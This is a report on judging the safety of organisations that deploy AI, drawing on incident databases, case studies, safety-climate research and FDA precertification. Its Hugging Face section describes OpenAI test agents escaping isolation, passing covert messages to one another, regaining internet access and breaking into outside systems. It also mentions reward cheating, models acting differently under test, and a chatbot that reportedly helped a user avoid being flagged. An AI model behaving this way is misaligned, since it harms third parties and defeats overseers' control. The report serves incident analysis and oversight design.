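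The editors' interests also affect the counts. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of manipulated election media there had prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search also suggests that editors would find many more incidents in other countries if they looked as hard.

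Near misses are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare organisations. Atherton and McGregor accept a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but they usually leave out one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They include cases where a lawyer files a brief with citations that an AI invented, but normally exclude those where a firm finds the invented citations in a private draft. This is reasonable for a database of harm, but it leaves out many of the organisations whose checks worked. Mandatory reporting of serious incidents would not fill this gap unless it also covered mistakes that staff caught in time.

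Suppose two law firms each use AI to help write 1,000 briefs. The first firm's tool invents citations in 20 of them, and its staff catch 19. The second firm's tool invents citations in only two, and its staff catch one. Each firm files one brief with invented citations. If the press reports both, the incident database would gain two entries that look alike, although the first firm mainly needs a better tool and the second needs better checking.

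Counting the mistakes that staff caught would show that the first firm stops 95% of its errors and the second only 50%. Only the firms have those figures, and they have little reason to publish them. Even they may not know the true percentages, since an invented citation that nobody notices is missing from both counts. Planting errors, as in the test of the insurer's monitoring, would give a better estimate.

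## Three failures investigated in detail

An investigator with logs, videos and staff interviews can answer questions that an incident database leaves open. Three failures left unusually detailed records: a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, a school shooting in Canada in February 2026 by someone OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT, and an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The same four questions apply to each: what the AI did, what the organisation knew and when, who could have acted, and what change would probably have altered the outcome.

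In all three cases, the organisation that deployed the AI had also developed it, so these cases provide little evidence about deployers that buy their models, such as the insurer.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame.

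The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path, and it detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

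Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when this wait began. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

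The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds.

Uber had reason to expect both failures. Its operators often encountered people crossing in the middle of the road, and it trained them for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. A camera faced every operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos.

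About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. Nobody at the company worked solely on judging whether the tests were safe. The head of operations, who was responsible for running the tests, also had a safety manager's duties.

Investigators could estimate what would have happened if one thing had been different:

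| Change | Estimated result | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo |
| Uber's software from six months later | Braking starts more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and there is no collision | Uber |
| An operator who watches the road | 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe | NTSB |

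Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and both companies had an interest in good results. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of Volvo on a track, and the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it. Uber had switched off Volvo's braking because the two systems' radars interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

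Either better software or better supervision would probably have saved the woman's life. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of precautions against inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also blamed insufficient state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

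The NTSB argued that experimental software is bound to fail sometimes, so the risk of testing it depends on the safeguards around it. This is a good reason to examine the organisation. By asking how often managers watched the videos, an assessor could have learned about a serious weakness before anyone died. Uber's accident records would have been less useful. They listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's.

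An assessor could also have found the weakness by testing the car. Moving a dummy across a test track away from a crosswalk would probably have exposed the software's problem, and Uber already knew that people cross real roads this way.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, six of them at a school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

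O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, gives the company's version of events. An automated system flagged the user's account, and human reviewers examined it. They banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not refer the case to the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" of violence that a referral then required.

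The user had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI staff debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some wanted to contact the police. Management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

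Detection therefore worked in June 2025. OpenAI's software picked out one account from among hundreds of millions of users' accounts, and employees saw the danger clearly enough to argue about it. The dispute is about whether the company should have passed the warning to the police, who had powers it lacked.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that is seeking clients in the case, reports OpenAI's argument for its high threshold, that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. In an invented example, reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, ten of which belong to people who will go on to attack someone. A strict rule might refer 100 accounts, including two of the ten. A looser rule might refer 2,000, including eight. The looser rule would warn the police about six more attackers, but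 would also send them to 1,894 more people who would not have attacked anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the real figures, which cannot be estimated from one shooting.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule. O'Leary writes that the company consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and now recognises that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities.

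O'Leary dates the work with experts to several months before the letter, which OpenAI sent 16 days after the attack. The company may therefore already have had the looser rule when the attack happened. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts that reviewers had banned but not referred under the old rule, and might have referred this one in time. O'Leary does not mention such a review. An assessor could check whether an organisation reconsiders its earlier decisions when it changes its threshold.

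A referral might not have prevented the attack, because the police already knew the attacker. The Gentle Light's *Tumbler Ridge police say they visited suspect's home repeatedly*, a brief summary of what police told reporters, says officers had gone to the home several times over mental health concerns. About two years before the attack, they had seized guns there, but they returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. Another Gentle Light summary says police had apprehended the attacker more than once under the province's mental health law.

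This evidence can support either side. Police who had already intervened several times might have treated OpenAI's warning as one more report about a familiar person. Or the descriptions of gun violence might have been the new information that made them act. The police have not released enough information to settle the question. In September, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details* (Bronskill, 2026) reported that police were still withholding details of the guns because the investigation was active, so outsiders cannot judge how much a new search of the home would have helped.

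OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. The chatbot's own behaviour has also become part of the dispute. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, says he has read large parts of the conversations in both accounts. In an interview for *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he said the chatbot had advised the attacker on how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused violent requests, but the attacker got round the refusals.

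The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that Follman's article does not describe its sources. Joveski (2026) writes in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* that another media report in November alleged that the chatbot had also given advice about weapons.

If these reports are accurate, the model failed too, and a more consistent one would have given the attacker less help. The reports also make it less certain that detection worked. Follman could not get OpenAI to say whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. If they had not, the company had a problem with detection as well as escalation.

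Any estimate of what a different decision would have changed is less precise here than in Tempe, where engineers can calculate how far a Volvo travels before it stops. An investigator estimating the effect of a referral has to guess what several police officers, doctors and relatives would have done over eight months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The third failure happened at a developer, OpenAI, during internal deployment. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet. The agents escaped that isolation, looked for material that would help them with the test, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

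OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually full list of dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other in a shared internal software service, then reached the internet through it | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service during an ExploitGym run | An alert led staff to the run and the messages, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
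| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert led staff to discover the takeover, and they rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a security incident, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
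| 19–20 July | Gained extensive access to OpenAI's own research systems | A third alert led staff to stop ExploitGym and find the link to Hugging Face |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Staff correctly traced it to agents that were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. If staff had stopped the test until they understood this behaviour, they would probably have prevented or at least delayed the attack. Agents had behaved similarly during training in May, so stopping one test might not have been enough.

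The July response suggests that the warning did not reach everyone who needed it. Responders had found the agents' messages on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in July that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. Without that information, the second alert must have looked more like an ordinary security flaw. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing within two days, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

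The model was responsible for much of the failure. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, it had sometimes earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and this probing became more common as training went on. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, took part in the same incident but did much less. This suggests a real difference between the models, although a fair comparison would have to account for how many agents ran on each.

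The test itself made the misbehaviour worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could have lowered the rate of misbehaviour by removing impossible tasks from the test, but ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, and OpenAI could not remove those for every deployer.

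### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. It compared the simple instructions it uses for testing research models with its production setup, the instructions and surrounding software its customers get. The production setup could reduce how often this happened by more than 100-fold. OpenAI attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's setup in one part of its report and to the setup of Codex, its coding tool, in another.

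This effect is much larger than that of better instructions in the Hong Kong simulation. It is also among the most direct evidence that the system around a model can matter a great deal even when the model stays the same. An assessor who tested only the bare model would greatly overestimate how often customers would see this behaviour, while one who tested only ChatGPT would greatly underestimate the danger inside OpenAI's research environment.

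The figure warrants caution. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop this much, so some comparisons may have shown smaller reductions. It also designed the measurement after the attack, when it had good reason to reassure customers.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of compromising an outside system, and the production setup reduces this to 0.1%, the expected number of agents that do so falls from 100 to one. If the agents act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one compromises an outside system. The agents in the actual failure also shared what they found, so a single success could have helped many others.

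OpenAI also couldn't have run the test with every production safeguard in place, because its filters would have flagged the hacking that ExploitGym measures. It could perhaps have kept the instructions to stay within bounds, but a test of how dangerous a model can be will always need good isolation and somebody ready to stop it.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which software checks the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an earlier alert reached staff on 27 June and they let the test continue. The change to the rule for responding to alerts may be more important. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also working out who has the authority to stop a test, and building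 tools that would end one automatically if nobody responded.

An assessor could test these changes with a drill. OpenAI could run a harmless agent that imitates the behaviour of 27 June, without warning the staff on duty, and record how long they take to pause it.

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Warnings tend to look obvious to people who know the outcome. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. But the staff who saw them did not know which signals would matter, and may have been dealing with many others that came to nothing.

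A fairer way to judge them would be to give the same information to experienced people who do not know the outcome. An investigator could mix the 27 June alert with 50 others that turned out to be harmless, and ask which tests the reviewers would have stopped. If most reviewers stopped this test and few of the others, the original decision was poor. If they stopped nearly everything, they would have prevented the attack but also stopped most of OpenAI's testing. The same method would work for the account that OpenAI reviewed in June 2025, if the investigator could protect users' privacy.

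Investigators also choose cases because something went badly wrong, which makes it hard to tell which weaknesses are dangerous. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Presumably the software had similar faults on many of those trips, and some operators were looking at their phones. Suppose researchers examined ten companies that had suffered serious AI failures and found that eight had no safety manager. That would matter if only two in ten other companies lacked one, but would mean very little if eight in ten did.

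Theories of organisational accidents encourage investigators to look for organisational weaknesses such as missing procedures. Almost any company has some, so an investigator who looks hard enough will probably find one, whether or not it had much to do with the harm. The estimates for Tempe are valuable because they also address whether a particular change would have stopped the car.

Another difficulty is that the organisations under investigation often supply the evidence. The Tempe operator told the NTSB that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data and the streaming services' records contradicted her account. The investigators could discover this because they had access to records she did not control.

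Outsiders have had less access in the other two cases. For Tumbler Ridge, the public has OpenAI's letter, what unnamed people told newspapers, and Follman's account of the chats. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) describes how news organisations had to go to court even for the police records, hundreds of pages that were heavily redacted.

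OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings on the Hugging Face attack, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. This makes the account of the agents' behaviour more reliable than that of the company's own actions. OpenAI's admission that staff let the test continue on 27 June is believable because it is embarrassing. Its claims about the production setup and the new monitoring are flattering, so they need outside testing more.

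OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could safely continue. They may have lacked the authority to stop it, worried about the consequences of interrupting it, or thought that agents sending each other messages were harmless. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

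## Safety culture research in older industries

The National Transportation Safety Board traced the Uber crash partly to an inadequate safety culture, but one investigation can't show whether companies with poor safety cultures have more accidents. In mining, manufacturing, medicine and other older industries, researchers have tried to find out by comparing many workplaces. In a review of this research, Griffin and Curcuruto note that inquiries into major accidents consistently find management problems that contributed, but the statistical evidence is less consistent.

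### Why complex organisations have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a nuclear power station, for example, parts can affect each other in ways nobody expects and too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds more parts that can interact. The shared software service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet fits this description fairly well. A company that agreed with Perrow would put less effort into its culture and more into keeping its systems simple and separate, and would choose not to build some systems at all.

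Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic than Perrow. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, which seemed as complex as his examples but had few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Staff treated small oddities as warnings, rehearsed for emergencies, and in a crisis let whoever knew most decide, whatever their rank. By this standard, OpenAI's on-call staff should have stopped the test after the alert on 27 June.

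These two theories are hard to test against each other. A supporter of Perrow can always reply that an aircraft carrier with no disasters has been lucky so far. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a dangerous process has to give it instructions, get feedback from it and understand what it is doing. An accident can happen when one of these goes wrong, even if every component works as designed. Suppose the insurer's complaints desk correctly logs every complaint about flood cover and sends the manager a summary every ten weeks, as its procedure requires. The manager still finds out too late to protect most of the customers. Leveson's method puts the model,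 the staff and the regulator in the same diagram, so an analyst does not have to decide in advance which to examine. The method does not estimate how much each contributes to the risk.

### Measuring a culture

Researchers usually compare workplaces by surveying staff. They measure safety climate, which is what employees believe about their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) gives examples of the statements employees rate. A general survey might include "Safety is given a high priority by management", while one for truck drivers includes a statement about whether managers care more about punctual deliveries than about the driver's safety.

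A survey is a leading indicator, meant to give a warning before anyone gets hurt. An injury count is a lagging indicator. Companies also use audits and near-miss records as leading indicators, but these have problems too. An auditor can check that a procedure exists and that staff followed it that day, but staff may behave differently when no auditor is there. A rise in reported near misses could mean that the work has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report.

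Even injury counts are unreliable. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a reward. People who hide injuries will presumably hide near misses too. Underreporting also affects the research, because a company whose staff are afraid to report injuries could have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries.

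### Do the surveys predict injuries?

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated the correlation between safety climate and injuries. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that injuries fall in a straight line as the climate improves. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in injuries that differences in climate account for, though not necessarily cause.

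The table includes results from *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), which covered 90 studies, and from Beus and colleagues (2010) and Jiang and colleagues (2018).

| Meta-analysis | Whose climate and injuries | Which came first | Samples | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Individuals | Mixed | 27 | −0.14 | 2% |
| 2009 | Groups | Mixed | 13 | −0.39 | 15% |
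| 2010 | Individuals | Injuries | 32 | −0.16 | 3% |
| 2010 | Groups | Injuries | 10 | −0.29 | 8% |
| 2010 | Groups | Climate | 11 | −0.24 | 6% |
| 2018 | Individuals | Mixed | 47 | −0.14 | 2% |

The three meta-analyses share some studies, so they are not independent confirmations. They also adjust for measurement error in the questionnaires, which makes the correlations slightly stronger than those an assessor would see. Without that adjustment, the −0.39 correlation becomes −0.34, which accounts for 12% of the variation.

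The relationship is stronger for groups, perhaps because an average of many answers reflects the workplace better than one person's opinion does. A group also has more injuries to count than a single worker, which makes any relationship easier to detect.

The order of measurement matters because an injury can lower a worker's opinion of management. Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues used followed workplaces over time. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. For groups, earlier injuries predicted climate about as well as climate predicted later injuries. For individuals, they found only one study that measured climate first, of 49 workers.

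Meta-analyses differ on whether the correlation is stronger in studies that measured safety climate first. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found a stronger correlation in those studies (−0.33, compared with −0.22), but it mixed individuals with groups. The later analysis by Jiang and colleagues looked only at individuals and implies that correlations were about 0.13 closer to zero in studies that measured climate first, which is a big difference when the average is only −0.14.

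Measuring safety climate before injuries does not rule out other causes either. A factory with old machinery might have both unhappy workers and frequent injuries. Some questionnaires make this problem worse by asking how dangerous the job is, which depends on the work as well as on how the company handles safety. However, the correlation for groups does not seem to come from workers describing both their employer and their own injuries. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 in the studies that used medical or official injury records, compared with −0.21 in the two that relied on workers' own reports.

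Beus and colleagues found that staff's perception of managers' commitment to safety was the only part of the surveys that consistently predicted injuries across workplaces. In the studies that measured safety climate first, this perception had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries.

### How much is 6%?

An assessor could not safely use a survey like this to pass or fail a company. If climate scores and injury rates both followed bell curves, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that about 58% of groups with below-average climate scores had above-average injury rates. An assessor who failed every group with a below-average score would be wrong about the other 42%.

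Organisations can still matter a lot when this percentage is low. Suppose half of all work groups average one injury a year, the other half average one every two years, and a survey perfectly identifies which groups are which. Because luck strongly affects the number of injuries in any single year, the survey would account for only about 8% of the variation in injuries, a correlation of about −0.28. A correlation close to the one that Beus and colleagues found could therefore arise even if some groups were twice as dangerous as others. With rarer accidents, luck would matter more and the same survey would explain even less of the variation.

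### Procedures and training

Regulators that certify organisations often examine a company's safety management system. There is less evidence for these systems than for managers' commitment. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between groups' safety systems and their injuries, but from only three samples. In the studies that measured safety climate before injuries, groups that rated their safety procedures more highly had slightly more injuries later (a correlation of 0.19). This result came from only four samples, with 96 groups in total, so it could easily be chance. Companies might also write better procedures when their work is dangerous.

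Research on training shows a similar gap between knowledge and outcomes. A meta-analysis of 90 reports found that safety training raised workers' knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, but raised voluntary safety activities, such as helping colleagues with a safety problem, by only 0.25. Christian and colleagues found that people who knew more about safety behaved much more safely (a correlation of 0.61), but the correlation between knowledge and injuries was only −0.11 and not statistically significant. Only three samples measured this, so knowledge may still reduce injuries. Similarly, the insurer could not conclude from good test scores after a course on AI that fewer customers were getting wrong answers.

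### Hospitals that save patients after complications

Surgery provides a more direct test of how organisations respond when something goes wrong. PSNet's *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* summarises a study by Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in the US. The researchers divided the hospitals into five groups by death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

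| | Lowest-mortality hospitals | Highest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Patients had complications about equally often in both groups of hospitals, but the number who died afterwards differed greatly. Surgeons call a death after a treatable complication a "failure to rescue". Comparing only patients who had a major complication largely removes the effect of how well hospitals prevent complications. The remaining difference mostly reflects how quickly staff notice the problem, whether they call someone who can treat it, and how good the treatment is.

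The highest-mortality hospitals would save far more lives by responding to major complications as well as the best hospitals do than by matching the best hospitals' complication rate. About 39 of every 1,000 patients at the highest-mortality hospitals died after a major complication. That number would fall to 35 if these hospitals matched only the best hospitals' complication rate, and to 23 if they matched only their response.

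This result calls for some caution. Deaths after major complications make up only a little over half of the difference in total deaths between the two groups. The researchers also sorted the hospitals by deaths before comparing deaths, so some hospitals may have been in the worst group by chance. They did not test which practices make the difference. PSNet cites earlier research linking better surgical results to nurse staffing and intensive care specialists, which suggests that a good response may depend as much on money as on culture.

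In the earlier formula for expected harm, the complication rate corresponds to the rate of harmful actions, and deaths after complications to the share the organisation fails to stop. In the invented example, the strong organisation let through one-fiftieth as much harm as the weak one. The best and worst fifths of these hospitals differ by a factor of only 1.7, much less than the tenfold difference in cheating between leading AI models in Gray Swan's tests. Companies that use AI probably vary more than hospitals, which all have to employ trained doctors and nurses, but that does not justify assuming a 50-fold difference without measuring it.

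### The checklist that worked, and then didn't

In 2009, Haynes and colleagues published a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. After hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Health services around the world quickly adopted checklists, and Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them.

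*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A later study of children's surgery in Ontario also found no improvement in complications.

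The Ontario result is consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it does not show that checklists are useless. But it rules out anything like the halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues found. Ontario's patients were at lower risk on average, which might have left less room for improvement, but even among those who stayed in hospital overnight, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%.

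One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, since staff are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

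This explanation is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues had no independent record of how staff used the checklists. The original improvement may also have been overstated. Haynes and colleagues compared hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, and staff who knew that researchers were watching may have been more careful in other ways. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that a surgical checklist works. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the 2009 improvement happened even though teams did not complete every item, and describes a debate about whether the checklist itself or a change in culture caused it. Other studies that found large benefits combined a checklist with team training or used a much longer set of checks.

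The figures for individual hospitals also show how easily a company could mislead itself. Complications fell significantly at six of the 101 Ontario hospitals and rose significantly at three, but chance alone would produce about five significant changes. A manager at one of the six could have sincerely presented the checklist as a success.

The main lesson for an assessor of AI deployers is that a reported compliance rate of 98% or more came with no clear benefit. An insurer could just as easily report that a person approves 99% of its chatbot's difficult answers, but the assessor would learn more by watching some of those approvals or planting a few errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

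### Does any of this apply to AI?

Jiang and colleagues' samples came from industries such as construction, healthcare, manufacturing and transport. Researchers could give similar questionnaires to the staff of AI companies, but the answers might not predict accidents as well as factory workers' answers do. Outsiders know about the culture of AI developers largely from incidents such as those at OpenAI, which show how staff handled a few warnings but not how they usually handle them.

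David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, wants AI companies to build a safety culture but sees several difficulties. People who work on AI do not agree on what the main risks are, whereas everyone in a mine knows that the roof can fall in. Older industries reinforce their safety cultures with checklists and drills for dangers that staff face regularly, and people take more care when they could be hurt themselves. Many AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else. AI companies have also inherited habits that are hard to change from universities, where few researchers worry that their work is dangerous, and from startups, which value speed.

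The surgical evidence partly addresses the point about personal danger. Complications harm patients rather than surgeons, yet some hospitals respond to them much better than others. Staff can apparently learn to protect other people. However, surgeons meet their patients, while an engineer may never meet anyone who uses the model.

AI companies also have many small failures to learn from. Catastrophes may be rare, but agents cheat, delete the wrong file or ignore a restriction often enough for testers to count. A team could review each case as a near miss, and would soon have more of them than most building sites. It is less clear whether studying small failures teaches people to prevent large ones. Most of the injuries in the safety climate studies were ordinary workplace accidents, and a chemical plant with no such accidents could still explode.

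Manheim suggests that companies look for future risks by using formal risk analysis, audits, and test attacks on their own systems, which would give staff something to rehearse before a disaster. He also warns that in a company where people don't care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, which may be what happened in Ontario. An audit of such a company might still be useful because it could make the lack of safety public.

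Researchers would also have far less data than in older industries. *Scoping Review of Leading Indicators* (2024), by the British health economics consultancy YHEC, cites an estimate of 395 million non-fatal work injuries a year worldwide. A study needs about 134 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. There are far fewer than 134 leading AI developers, so comparing their cultures could not reliably detect a relationship of this size. Researchers could instead compare teams within the large developers, or several hundred companies that deploy AI. They could also time reactions to planted errors, as in the trial suggested for insurers' chatbots, rather than count serious accidents.

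The pace of change is another problem. Beus and colleagues found that climate surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and the average period was only about nine months. They suggest that new technology, staff changes and other events gradually make a survey outdated. A developer might release several models in nine months, each with new permissions, and would then have to repeat its survey often. Even a good culture would not be enough for staff to recognise a new model's failures.

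The biggest difference from older industries is that an AI system may respond to the precautions against it, whereas a wet floor or a surgical complication does not change to avoid detection. Some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly found ways to regain internet access. In Leveson's terms, this could corrupt the feedback that the people in control depend on. When reports of near misses fall, a factory manager has to ask whether staff are hiding them, but an AI developer has to ask whether staff or the model is hiding them.

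Banks have long faced hazards that adapt, because fraudsters change their methods when the bank improves its checks. A careful culture still helps against an adaptive opponent, but a good record is weaker evidence of safety, since the opponent may have found a method that nobody has noticed. The hospital lesson about responding quickly is limited in the same way, because staff can only respond to a failure they can see. Drills can show whether people act on a warning, but the developer has to test the model and the monitoring to find out whether they would get one.

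## Regulators that certified organisations

Safety climate surveys are too imprecise to use for deciding whether a company gets a licence, but a regulator can also visit the company, read its records and question its staff. If these checks provided enough evidence that a company was trustworthy, the regulator could approve it once and spend less time reviewing each of its products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, explored this idea in its software precertification pilot from 2017 to 2022.

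### Appraising the company first

The US legal framework for medical devices dates from 1976. In *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a working model for certifying software developers, the FDA wrote that makers of physical devices change their products every few months to years, and software developers every few weeks to months. The FDA proposed to examine the developer in an "excellence appraisal". A company that passed could sell its lower-risk software without having each product reviewed first, and would get a shorter review for riskier software. In return, the company would keep sending the FDA data on how its products performed in use.

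The appraisal had five principles:

| Principle | What the company had to do well |
|---|---|
| Product quality | Develop, test and maintain its software |
| Patient safety | Treat patients' safety as critical in every decision |
| Clinical responsibility | Evaluate products clinically, and allow for how patients and staff use them |
| Cybersecurity responsibility | Protect products and deal with security problems early |
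| Proactive culture | Look for problems, find out what users need, and keep learning |

The FDA said in 2019 that each appraisal took three or four days. Its team included experts in software, clinical matters, product review, compliance and business operations. They followed selected products through the company's work. They also asked for figures showing that each process was effective and for examples of decisions that used those figures. The FDA let companies choose which business unit the team would examine because culture can vary a lot within a large company, but this also let a company put forward its best unit.

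More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It chose them partly for their record of quality. That was sensible for learning how good companies work, but the pilot could not then show whether an appraisal can tell a good company from a bad one, because if all nine were good, an appraiser who passed every company would have made no mistakes.

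All nine make medical products rather than treat patients, so the pilot is better evidence about assessing AI developers than about assessing deployers such as hospitals.

### Two tests against ordinary review

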